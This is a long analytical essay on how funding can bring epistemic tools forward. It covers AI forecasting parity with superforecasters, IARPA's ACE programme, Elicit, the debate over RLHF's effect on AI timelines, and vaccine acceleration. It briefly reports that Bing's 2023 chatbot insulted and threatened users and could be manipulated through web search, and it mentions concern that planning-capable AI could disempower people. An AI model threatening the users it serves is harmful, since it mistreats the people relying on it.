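Parity seems to have come sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, and the others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the median superforecast on market questions. On an early leaderboard that counts only statistical questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

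This result comes from a test of whether the data could plausibly have come from two equally accurate forecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for xAI and Google DeepMind. These are all too high to show that the systems are worse than superforecasters, but the lower values are weak grounds for calling the xAI and Google DeepMind systems equally accurate.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the announcement in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that AI systems keep improving while the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

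Another problem with ForecastBench's market questions is that forecasters can see the current market price, so they can do well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, a post on a forecasting forum, Dominus (2026) checked 527 entrants in August and found that 442 had done worse than the price they were given. None had clearly beaten it, after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

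When Cassi's forecast differs a lot from the market price, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. An earlier version of the system scored nearly 0.01 better with this step than without it, which is about seven months of progress at ForecastBench's yearly rate of improvement. But a question about a ministry's internal project has no market price, so this step can't improve the forecast.

The January leaderboard also shows how small a lead over general models can be. Cassi used a long pipeline and two OpenAI models, and tied for second place with xAI. xAI gave an early version of Grok 4.20 ordinary search tools and averaged eight of its forecasts. It had not yet fully released that model, so Cassi's scaffold may have given people limited to public models this level of performance a few months early, but it gave no lead over xAI itself.

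The best bots also came close to human level in live results from Metaculus. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the team of ten bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, compared with −1.25 in the spring. Neither score was statistically significantly different from zero. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. A team of all 274 bots did much worse, at −12.08, so parity applies only to the best systems.

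### If forecasting has a ceiling

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI won't forecast much better than trained humans. Their prediction assumes that chance limits accuracy and that human forecasters are already close to that limit. In the passage Astral Codex Ten quotes, they compare AI especially with teams of trained humans who have simple automated tools.

The best achievable average Brier score depends on how uncertain the events are. If an event really has a 9% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 9%, and its expected Brier score is 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.082. A forecaster can beat that on one question through luck, but not on average over many such questions. The superforecasters' 0.081 would be about as good as possible if every question had a 9% chance, but far from the best possible if the outcomes were nearly certain. Nobody knows the true chances, so we can't tell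 from the scores how much forecasters could still improve.

The limit may be further off. In a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters were clearly not at the limit, and it would be a coincidence if the best humans were. Telling the Future adds that AI agents still have fixable faults, such as failing to open some web pages, and that they can do a week's human research in half an hour. This argument is plausible, though its author works with Preseen.

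The summer Metaculus results are consistent with a ceiling but are only weak evidence for one. The bot team improved by about one point in roughly four months, while general progress of 0.9 points a month would predict three to four. Both seasons' scores are too uncertain to distinguish the two rates. The professionals may be improving too, since Metaculus notes that they have had time to practise as a team and now have better AI tools. Scott Alexander, who generally disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan but has found no decisive answer to their prediction, expects a good idea of who is right within a year and a clear answer within two.

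A ceiling would reduce the total value of a lead. Suppose that general models start 16 points below the ceiling and gain one point a month, and that a specialised team stays eight points ahead until it reaches the ceiling, which happens in month 8. Its lead then shrinks steadily to zero by month 16, when the general models reach the ceiling too. Summed over every month, the lead comes to 64 points for the first eight months and 32 for the next eight, or 96 in total. Without a ceiling, a team that kept rebuilding its system to stay eight points ahead would add eight points to the total every month, or 288 over three years.

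If there is a ceiling, a funder should expect one limited period of benefit that the team cannot renew. The team still brings top human accuracy forward by eight months, which could be valuable if important decisions fall in those months. But work that starts after general models have nearly reached the ceiling gains almost nothing, and much of the period of benefit may already be over for ordinary short-range questions.

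A small team also benefits when its model reaches the accuracy ceiling, because a better general model released later won't be more accurate. The team still has to give its model current information, but it can stop trying to improve accuracy and concentrate on making forecasts cheap and easy to use. A small trained model might then stay useful longer than one competing to be the most accurate.

Any ceiling on AI forecasting probably differs by type of question. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a policy would affect crime if adopted, than on ordinary ones. Experts there thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, which are often the ones that matter for decisions. The institute is now testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which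 researchers can replay the same position many times, change one thing, and see the full range of results. Replaying positions might also help train forecasters, since they could learn from the actual probability of an event instead of a single outcome. It is unknown whether a skill learned in a game would carry over to real policies.

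## Two earlier attempts to advance epistemic tools: IARPA's forecasting programme and Elicit

The superforecasters whom ForecastBench uses as its human benchmark came out of an earlier attempt to speed up an epistemic capability. In 2010, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) to make forecasts of world events more accurate. ACE had government money, a clear measure of success and an obvious customer in the intelligence agencies. Its best team did better than IARPA had asked, but the agencies hardly used the results. By contrast, the AI research assistant Elicit, which came out of a small non-profit called Ought, found users quickly, but other companies were about to build similar tools.

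### IARPA's tournament

Jason Matheny, ACE's first manager, took up the problem after reading *Expert Political Judgment*, a 2005 book by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Tetlock had collected experts' forecasts over twenty years and found that many were little better than chance. In the Statecraft interview *How to Predict the Future*, Matheny recalled that the subject seemed neglected, given how valuable better judgement could be in foreign policy.

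Researchers already knew that the plain average of many people's forecasts was hard to beat. Newer work suggested that giving some forecasters more weight could beat it, but nobody had tested this in detail on large numbers of people. IARPA's call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), asked each team to improve on the plain average by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third. IARPA also planned to test whether users understood the forecasts and, in the fourth year, to try the software with intelligence analysts. The milestones covered accuracy and comprehension, but not whether any report or decision would use the forecasts.

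Five teams took part between 2011 and 2015, each recruiting its own volunteers. The teams answered about 100 questions a year, such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. Every day they sent their forecasts to an independent evaluator, who scored them once the outcomes were known. According to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study, four of the five teams struggled to find and keep enough volunteers, because forecasting took about an hour a week.

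### How the Good Judgment Project won

The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues attribute its success to finding talented forecasters, training them, putting them in teams, grouping the best ones together, and combining forecasts with a better formula.

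The training, a short online course, taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, to average estimates from different sources, and to watch for overconfidence. The case study puts the benefit of an hour's class at about 10%. The project tested teamwork by randomly assigning volunteers to work alone or in groups, and the groups did significantly better in all four years.

At the end of each year the project picked the top 2% of forecasters, called them superforecasters, and put them in teams together. They stayed accurate over hundreds of questions. If they had mostly been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average the next year.

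The formula gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. It averaged the forecasts as odds on a logarithmic scale, then raised the resulting odds to a power that the team estimated from data. A power above 1 pushes the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%. This makes sense because each person knows only part of the evidence, so if many people independently arrive at 70%, the group may know enough to justify a higher figure. The case study gives the example of moving an average of 70% to 90%, which would take a power of about 2.6.

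Mellers and colleagues report that the formula beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%. The case study gives a gain of about 70% over the benchmark, more than the other four teams' gains combined. The figures probably use different comparison groups, since IARPA had planned to recruit its own benchmark group. Both refer to Brier scores, so if the plain average had scored 0.20, a formula that was 60% better would have scored 0.08. The team tried many formulas, and choosing the best one afterwards would normally exaggerate its advantage. But this one came out ahead in each of the four years, which luck alone is unlikely to explain.

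The comparison with professionals is harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, states that the project easily outperformed US intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. But part of the project's accuracy came from the formula, so unless the analysts' forecasts went through an equally good one, we can't tell from this comparison whether the volunteers themselves were better forecasters. This may not matter much to an agency choosing a system, since it could use the formula on its own analysts.

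### What the programme cost

IARPA's call for proposals did not set a budget, but two of the contracts give a rough idea of the cost. George Mason University announced in September 2011 that its team had received $2.2 million. Washington Technology's *Jacobs works to boost ODNI's forecasting capabilities* (2011) put the potential value of another team's four-year contract at about $11 million. If the other three contracts fell between these two, the five together were worth $20 million to $46 million. The programme's actual cost could be lower, because IARPA decided each year whether to keep funding each team, or higher, because this estimate excludes the independent evaluation.

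According to the case study, the volunteers received only a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, although about 60% had graduate degrees and many spent dozens of hours a week on their forecasts.

More money would not have made the research much faster. The project needed a year of real events to identify its first superforecasters, and then had to wait for more events to show that their skill lasted. A team that started three years later would therefore have finished about three years later, however well funded it was. For this kind of work, starting earlier brings the results forward by roughly the same amount.

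### What governments adopted

US intelligence agencies already had their own crowd forecasting system, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, which opened on a classified network in 2010. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) traces its history. Analysts traded points on whether events would happen, and the price served as the forecast. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. Researchers later found that these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports, but they were less accurate than ACE's forecasts.

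One official estimated that finished reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in total, or once for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. The market also lacked a permanent home. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a time and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running an established system was not a research agency's job. Funding ran out in 2020.

The agencies made even less use of ACE's own methods. They circulated the Good Judgment Project's training module, but none of the 25 people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include forecasts from polls like the project's in a finished report.

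Matheny's account is more positive. He told Statecraft in 2023 that thousands of analysts had used crowdsourcing tools to make forecasts or other judgements between about 2009 and 2019. He knew of no similar activity in the US agencies by the time of the interview. Both accounts can be true, since analysts can make many forecasts that policymakers don't read.

IARPA continued to fund research. One programme built directly on ACE and ran a forecasting tournament on science and technology. Another combined human forecasters with machine learning. The University of Southern California won a multi-million-dollar grant under the second programme, according to Dawson's *USC ISI Leads IARPA Contract for developing Hybrid Forecasting Systems* (2017), and Intelligence Community News' *IARPA hybrid forecasting* reported a $14.5 million contract for Raytheon BBN in 2018. The Raytheon contract was larger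 than either of the two known ACE contracts. In 2017 IARPA also announced the public release of millions of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts.

Use of crowd forecasting spread a little outside the US government. Matheny said that IARPA's work had prompted Cosmic Bazaar, a crowd forecasting platform in the British intelligence community, and that working-level analysts there love it. In 2025 the charity evaluator GiveWell funded a project in which 25 superforecasters predicted the size of global health budgets. But in 2024, nine years after ACE ended, Turan, Hickman and Barrett were still making the case for crowd forecasting to the US intelligence community in *Collaborative Intelligence*.

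### Why accuracy was not enough

Samotin and colleagues sorted their interviewees' answers under five possible barriers. Fifteen of the 25 people pointed to bureaucratic politics, 14 to a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 12 to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only two mentioned that the tools were hard to use, and only two that their methods were opaque.

Several problems came from bureaucratic politics. No office had the job of putting the forecasts into reports, and analysts gained nothing professionally by citing them. One official thought mid-level staff would fear a permanent record of their mistakes. Another pointed out that a crowd forecast counts everyone's opinion equally, whatever their rank, which threatens people who have built careers on their expertise. Matheny mentioned a similar theory, which he attributed to Robin Hanson, that leaders care more about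 protecting their status than about accuracy, but said he had no good answer of his own.

The complaint about usefulness is a bigger problem for people who want to improve accuracy. One interviewee said most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether an event's chance is 20% or 40%. Another thought the designers had concentrated on questions they could score instead of questions that mattered to policy. If they are right, more accurate forecasts of the same events would have changed few decisions.

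The interviews are more reliable for separating common explanations from rare ones than for ranking the common ones, which differ by only one to three people. The sample was small, and the researchers found many of the interviewees through earlier forecasting projects. The answers they sorted also came from a question about how to get new forecasting initiatives past the research stage, not a direct question about why the old ones had failed, so people may have mentioned whatever they thought somebody could fix.

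Many interviewees suggested the same remedy, a senior official who would ask for the forecasts. One thought that if some appeared in the President's Daily Brief, the president's intelligence summary, other offices would want them too. Another thought a few stories about forecasts that had changed a decision would help more than any rigorous study of accuracy. Fifteen of the 25 supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them, but some opponents thought this would become box-ticking.

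### Whether AI forecasts will do better

In an essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden guesses at why judgmental forecasting never spread, and ACE fits only half of his guess. As he suggested, the analysts' profession was slow to change, but the volunteers, who were outsiders, seem to have beaten the professionals at forecasting. They still never came close to replacing anyone, because better probabilities improve only a small part of an analyst's job, which also includes finding information, explaining it and knowing what a minister will ask next.

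Finnveden expects AI to spread more easily partly because it will eventually have many other advantages over human experts, giving people strong reasons to switch. The interviews suggest some specific ones. One official complained that crowd forecasts came without reasoning, which an AI system can supply along with its probability. Policymakers can also ask an AI system their own questions, whereas the prediction market covered only questions its organisers had chosen. Scoring an AI system's forecasts is also unlikely to embarrass anyone unless someone compares them with the analysts' forecasts.

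AI helps less with the other barriers. AI forecasting still needs an office to run it and a senior person who wants to read the forecasts, and it threatens experts' status at least as much as crowd forecasting does. The explanations may also create a new problem, since a fluent argument can make a bad forecast persuasive. Finnveden tentatively leaned towards improving AI forecasting outside government first and offering it to officials later, because he expected governments to be difficult to work with. ACE gives some reason to doubt this view, since its researchers improved the method first and then no office would take it over.

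### Ought and Elicit

Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought, a non-profit research group, in the late 2010s. Ought wanted advances in AI to improve human judgement, and not only performance on tasks that are easy to grade. Its early experiments tested whether people could answer a hard question by dividing it into small pieces, with each person seeing only one piece. If this worked, AI systems could answer the pieces and people could check the answers.

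Ought's first version of Elicit, in 2020, helped people express forecasts as probability distributions. In 2021 Ought turned it into a research assistant that used language models such as GPT-3. A user typed a question and got a table of relevant academic papers, with a short summary of each paper's findings on the question. Users could add columns for details such as the number of participants. Charitable grants paid for the work until 2023, when Elicit became a separate company with about $9 million from investors.

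The size of Elicit's lead depends on which later product counts as its equal. In February 2023, about 14 months after the end of 2021, Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing that searched the web and cited its sources. It did not build tables of evidence from papers, so 14 months may be too short. Google released its Deep Research agent, which spends several minutes searching and then writes a long report, in December 2024, and OpenAI released its own in February 2025. Elicit was about three years ahead of these agents, but they could do much more than the Elicit of 2021, so three years is too long for a like-for-like comparison.

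The time gained was probably shorter than either figure. Consensus, a start-up with a similar search engine for academic papers, opened to the public in 2022. If it would have opened without Elicit's example, researchers would have had a comparable tool within about a year anyway. The investors' money also suggests that there was commercial demand for this kind of product soon after the charitable phase.

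Ought's methods don't seem to have shaped the agents that followed. In 2022 its founders argued for building AI systems from steps that people can inspect, and for supervising those steps instead of only the final result. OpenAI trained its Deep Research agent end to end with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, which is close to the approach Ought's founders had argued against. Elicit may still have influenced its rivals by showing that researchers wanted such a tool, but a company that could see people pasting papers into ChatGPT would have learned the same thing.

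### Which arrival dates moved

ACE most clearly brought forward the capability date. How far depends on when someone else would have run a similar experiment. Companies had little reason to organise thousands of volunteers for four years and publish the results, so a delay of three years without ACE seems plausible, though this is a guess. At $20 million to $46 million, each month gained would have cost roughly $0.5 million to $1.3 million. IARPA didn't have to make such an estimate, since, according to Matheny, its standard questions for choosing programmes do not include whether the work would get done otherwise.

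The tool date also moved earlier, since Good Judgment now sells superforecasters' predictions to anyone who can afford them. The use date in US intelligence reports did not move, because regular use has not begun. The use date in Britain probably moved earlier, if Cosmic Bazaar would have started later or not at all without IARPA's example. ACE may also have brought AI forecasting forward a little by supplying a way to measure it. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the AI forecasting benchmark ForecastBench.

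Elicit didn't move the capability date much, because the general models it used could already summarise papers when given the text. It brought the tool date forward by perhaps a year. The use date for researchers moved with it, since they can sign up for a website the day it opens without asking their employer. An intelligence agency needs an office and a budget line first. A tenth of ACE's estimated cost, or $2 million to $5 million, might have paid for a small office to run the forecasts for several years, but according to the interviewees, the office would also have needed a senior official who asked to see them.

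## Reinforcement learning from human feedback: speeding up a technique others would have found

ACE and Elicit probably had little effect on the pace of AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's preferences, may have had a larger effect. Researchers who worried about the dangers of advanced AI did much of the early work on it, and OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT. Some of those researchers and their critics have since argued in public about how much the work sped up AI.

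*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the technique in three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples to respond to users' questions. People then compare its answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

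A model that has had none of this training continues whatever text it receives. Lambert gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush and then rambled about the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar. A model trained with RLHF and related methods answered in two sentences. Developers can also get much of this improvement from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Much of the dispute is about how well chatbots would have done with supervised fine-tuning alone.

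### What Christiano thinks he changed

Paul Christiano first wrote about reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He wanted to show that it worked so that people could move on to harder versions, such as having AI systems help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone. He hoped to have it working on language models in the first half of 2018, but his colleague Geoffrey Irving's team didn't finish the first language model project until 2019.

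Christiano is sure that someone else would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, but he gives no date. For example, he thinks John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would have done "this or something else equally good". If nobody had adopted RLHF, he thinks the most likely reason would be that cruder methods worked just as well.

He does estimate the effect on AI as a whole, but calls the estimate a wild guess. His work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 might put him among the 100 people who sped up AI the most, but not among the top ten. He thinks it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

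Christiano thinks the effect was small for several reasons. Safety researchers were a small fraction of the people working on AI, they weren't trying to speed it up, and extra researchers add less when many others are already at work. He also thought that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF and that RLHF didn't yet matter much to companies' revenue. Without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they found out. He expects this to cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

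His group may therefore have brought RLHF forward by a year or two, but AI as a whole by only days. The first estimate depends on how soon someone else would have developed RLHF, and the second also depends on how much the lack of RLHF was holding back AI progress.

### The objection from ChatGPT

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's essay. He objected that ChatGPT had just become a hit and that RLHF was about the only difference between it and GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. He thought ChatGPT alone was equivalent to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He also did not think RLHF was bound to happen. Nearly two and a half years had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he knew of no other laboratory focused on making AI more capable that had set up its own RLHF,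 except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

Christiano replied that RLHF had improved the model only modestly. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was designed for conversation, it was easy for anyone to use, and the public hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought a version trained to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that people would have noticed the progress eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which came three and a half months after ChatGPT. So he preferred to ask how much investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long, rather than count the whole $10 billion as new.

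The two then came closer to agreeing on how much ChatGPT had raised AI spending. Habryka said he was counting all AI spending in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2 to 5%. In the effort model, an extra $10 billion in a field of that size brings progress forward by one to two and a half weeks if spending stays level, and by less if it keeps growing. Christiano estimated one to two weeks, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he guessed that without ChatGPT's release, artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly anything people can) would have come one to four weeks later.

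Habryka put the figure at 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending does, and so would have three to five times the effect per dollar. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

They disagree even more about how much of the effect came from RLHF. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to it, which implies that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano didn't give a share. If we assume a tenth, purely for illustration, his estimate for ChatGPT implies less than three days for RLHF. All of these numbers are guesses by people with a stake in the answer.

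Habryka also objected that safety researchers had told him their work on RLHF was valuable partly because it probably wouldn't otherwise happen, so they couldn't answer concerns about its harm by saying that others would have done it anyway. Christiano answered that he had always expected RLHF to happen eventually, and that the value lay in having it earlier and starting on the next problem sooner. Another commenter argued that if others would have done the work anyway, it had no net effect. Christiano replied that, by the same argument, building ever larger language models would be harmless, and that speeding things up is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

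This defence depends on how well researchers used the extra time. The objection Christiano found most compelling is that most of the follow-up research didn't work well with models of GPT-3's size and began to work only with later ones. He had expected some of it to succeed on models about a hundred times smaller than it needed. If the objection is right, safety researchers could have worked on something else while others developed RLHF, and much of the time gained was wasted, just as an early scaffold is wasted if the archive it needs isn't ready.

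### What the other laboratories did

The clearest comparison of the two training methods is between two OpenAI models. In early 2022 OpenAI offered text-davinci-002, trained to imitate the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. A few days before ChatGPT, it released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with a reward model. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested real but modest gains. But other commenters pointed out that the models may also have differed in their data and other training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. One user who had tested the older model in conversation found ChatGPT much better from its first day.

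Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, soon insulted and threatened some users. Habryka took this as evidence that a company without RLHF ended up with a product it couldn't sell. He relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Someone else blamed careless training, because the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF, including one from Google, did not. The chatbot also searched the web, which gave hostile users another way to manipulate it. The episode is evidence that companies need some way to control a chatbot's behaviour, but only weak evidence that the method had to be RLHF.

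Other laboratories started similar work early. Anthropic published research on RLHF in April 2022, and DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained with it, that September. Neither project was fully independent of OpenAI's work. DeepMind researchers had co-written the first RLHF paper with Christiano in 2017, and Irving had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he worked on Sparrow. Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, had been Christiano's manager and had persuaded him to start with feedback from real people. Without the OpenAI project, Anthropic's research and Sparrow might have come later.

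Supervised fine-tuning developed more independently. In September 2021, Google researchers described training a model on a wide range of written instructions, months before OpenAI published its own instruction-following model. This supports Christiano's view that developers would soon have had some way to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

Rivals released chatbots soon after OpenAI did. In March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, Google opened Bard to the public and Anthropic began offering Claude to outside developers. Part of that delay was by choice. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 without releasing it widely, and Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research. Meta, which had fewer people in common with OpenAI, released a chatbot trained with RLHF in July 2023, under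 eight months after ChatGPT. But Meta could follow published papers, so its speed shows how fast a company could copy RLHF, not how soon it would have invented it.

These dates suggest that removing only ChatGPT would have delayed a comparable public chatbot by no more than several months. Estimating the delay from removing OpenAI's whole research programme from 2017 on is much harder. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines a history without OpenAI or DeepMind, in which cloud companies sell raw language models as dull infrastructure and leave customers to fix the tone, and there is little interest in training on human preferences. This fictional history describes a plausible way for a technique to stay undeveloped after people are able to build it.

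### What has happened since

When Christiano wrote his essay, it was still reasonable to think that imitation might nearly match RLHF. According to Lambert, many early papers after ChatGPT's release proposed cheaper approximations based on limited supervised fine-tuning. Later research repeatedly showed that developers who want the best performance can't easily do without RLHF and related methods. Lambert explains that imitation trains a model word by word towards one answer, while RLHF compares whole answers and also teaches the model what to avoid. He says RLHF carries over far better to new kinds of task but costs more.

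This supports Habryka's view that RLHF was important, but it also makes it more likely that companies would have developed the technique soon after noticing its benefit. But they hadn't always noticed it. Habryka recalled Christiano arguing, before ChatGPT, that a lack of RLHF was probably not holding back commercial products, because otherwise more capabilities researchers would have been working on it.

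RLHF would also have been easier to develop later. Christiano says his group had discussed the possibility that AI systems would one day predict human preferences well enough to replace new human judgements, and developers now often use AI feedback alongside human feedback. Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of the process that turns a raw model into a product. The newest part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems whose answers software can check. If RLHF had come later, companies might have come to it through this technique, but nobody knows when.

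The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that RLHF played a crucial role in ChatGPT's launch by making it polite enough for customers, governments and the media, and that ChatGPT then helped start a furious race. He expects later techniques for controlling AI to do the same, because they make more powerful systems acceptable as products. He gives no estimate in weeks, so his argument supports the direction of Habryka's claim more than its size.

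### When work on one tool speeds up AI as a whole

Work on one capability can speed up AI in general in at least three ways. The method may be useful for other things, as RLHF was for almost every task a chatbot does. A successful product may attract publicity and money. And people who join an AI company for one purpose may end up helping it with others.

Some people think the last of these matters most. *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about a $30 million grant that Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI, partly in return for a board seat. One commenter thought the money had hardly sped up AI, but guessed that everyone who worked at OpenAI out of concern for doing good or for the long-term future had together brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. The commenter admitted that this estimate was higher than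 most. Christiano's view is similar in one respect, since he thinks the best argument that safety researchers did harm concerns their work on training language models, not RLHF.

These estimates range from a few days to three years, but they cover different things: one person's work, one product's release and the whole contribution of a group of employees. For a funder of epistemic tools, the comparable question is how much one project adds, and the answer depends on the kind of project.

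Forethought proposes checking how close a tool is to the core of AI research. A tool far from the core, such as an automated negotiator, can speed up general AI progress only by adding to the hype, or slow it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. The net effect is probably very small. Methods for automating research in one field, however, may help automate research elsewhere. In that case, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against how much better prepared the world would be if AI came a little later.

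80,000 Hours agrees that the hype from such projects will probably be insignificant beside the billions already going into AI. One product can be an exception, though. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. But much of the surprise came from abilities that the public hadn't known about, and a forecasting tool built on a model that millions of people already use would surprise them less.

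Fact checkers seem the safest of the main epistemic tools. Much of the work is collecting sources, checking claims and persuading people to trust the results, and little of that makes AI better at anything else. 80,000 Hours also considers them much safer than tools for strategic planning or persuasion.

Forecasting is a less clear case. A better search scaffold or a cheaper interface for forecasts should have almost no effect on AI research. But 80,000 Hours worries that AI systems that are great at forecasting might also be better at planning, and thinks systems that excel at planning could disempower people. The connection is fairly direct, because a planner has to predict the results of each available action before choosing one. Conditional questions about the effects of a policy, on which AI forecasters have lagged, require this kind of prediction. The most useful improvements to forecasting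 may therefore be the ones that help planning most.

Tools for reasoning about hard questions could have the largest spillovers. A research assistant that reads papers and suggests experiments for economists could do the same for AI researchers. Training a model to reason well where nobody can easily check the answer might require a new general method, as RLHF was, and AI companies would have strong reasons to use it elsewhere. Finnveden advised preferring methods that improve with computing power, so that the gains last, but those methods are also the most likely to spread to AI in general. An archive of checked claims does less to improve later models, but it is also much less likely to speed up their arrival.

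By a rough calculation, a project that brings a forecasting tool forward by six months and AI as a whole by two days is worth doing unless a day's delay to AI is worth more than three months of having the tool. If the project instead brings AI forward by eight weeks, it is worth doing only if a day's delay is worth less than about three days of having the tool. Eight weeks is 28 times as long as two days, and Christiano's and Habryka's estimates for RLHF differ by an even larger factor at their extremes. A funder who expects a project to spread as widely as RLHF did therefore can't decide whether to fund it by assuming that the spillover is small.

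## Vaccines: paying to save months

Governments and charities sometimes pay large sums to get a product sooner, and vaccines are a clear example. In 2020 the United States spent billions of dollars to speed up a COVID-19 vaccine. A decade earlier, a group of donors paid to bring a nearly finished vaccine to poor countries faster. Economists have tried to estimate how many months such programmes save and what a month is worth.

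### What Operation Warp Speed paid for

On 15 May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments. It aimed to produce 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. The departments had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, put the whole budget at $18 billion.

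The programme backed six vaccines of three types. Officials chose ones that could enter large trials between July and November 2020 and that companies could produce in quantities above 100 million doses by mid-2021. Two of them, one from Moderna and one from Pfizer and BioNTech, used messenger RNA (mRNA), which no licensed vaccine had used before. mRNA gives the body's cells instructions for making a piece of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise it.

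Backing several vaccines at once saves time as well as reducing risk. Suppose each vaccine has a one-in-four chance of working, independently of the others, and takes ten months to test. A buyer who tries them one after another will wait 40 months on average for one that works. A buyer who tries six at once has an 82% chance of finding at least one that works in ten months. The six real vaccines all targeted the same protein on the virus, so their chances were not independent, but four eventually won approval in the United States.

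### Running the steps in parallel

Companies usually develop a vaccine one step at a time. They test it in cells and animals, then in a few dozen people for safety, then in up to a few hundred, and finally in thousands to see whether it prevents disease. They build most of the factory capacity last. Two companies told GAO that this order is partly meant to limit financial risk, because each step is expensive and its results help companies decide whether to pay for the next.

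In 2020 the companies overlapped these steps. Every company that had begun its largest trial by January 2021 did so before finishing its first trial. At least three of the six started human trials before completing some of the animal studies, relying on data from similar vaccines or running both at the same time. One company said it would normally spend six months reviewing its mid-stage results before starting the final trial, but this time it took three weeks. All six still checked safety and antibody responses in a small number of people before giving the vaccine to thousands. Five had started commercial-scale production by January 2021, though regulators had authorised only two of the vaccines.

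In the effort model, money saves time by adding work, but vaccine makers can also save time by paying early for work that may turn out to be useless. Suppose that a factory costs $500 million and takes six months to build, and that the vaccine has a 50% chance of working. Building the factory during the trial, instead of waiting for the results, makes a successful vaccine available six months sooner but wastes $500 million if the vaccine fails. On average, building early wastes $250 million and saves three months, which is about $83 million for each month saved.

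A company will seldom take that bet alone, because most of the benefit of ending a pandemic sooner goes to other people. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, conclude that drug companies are unlikely to have private reasons to invest at the scale and speed best for society. Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, therefore recommend that buyers who want speed pay for factories directly and bear most of the risk of failure.

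Parallel work is wasteful when there is no hurry. D'Souza and colleagues point out that a funder with more time can try the most promising idea first, pay for the others only if it fails, and apply lessons from the early work.

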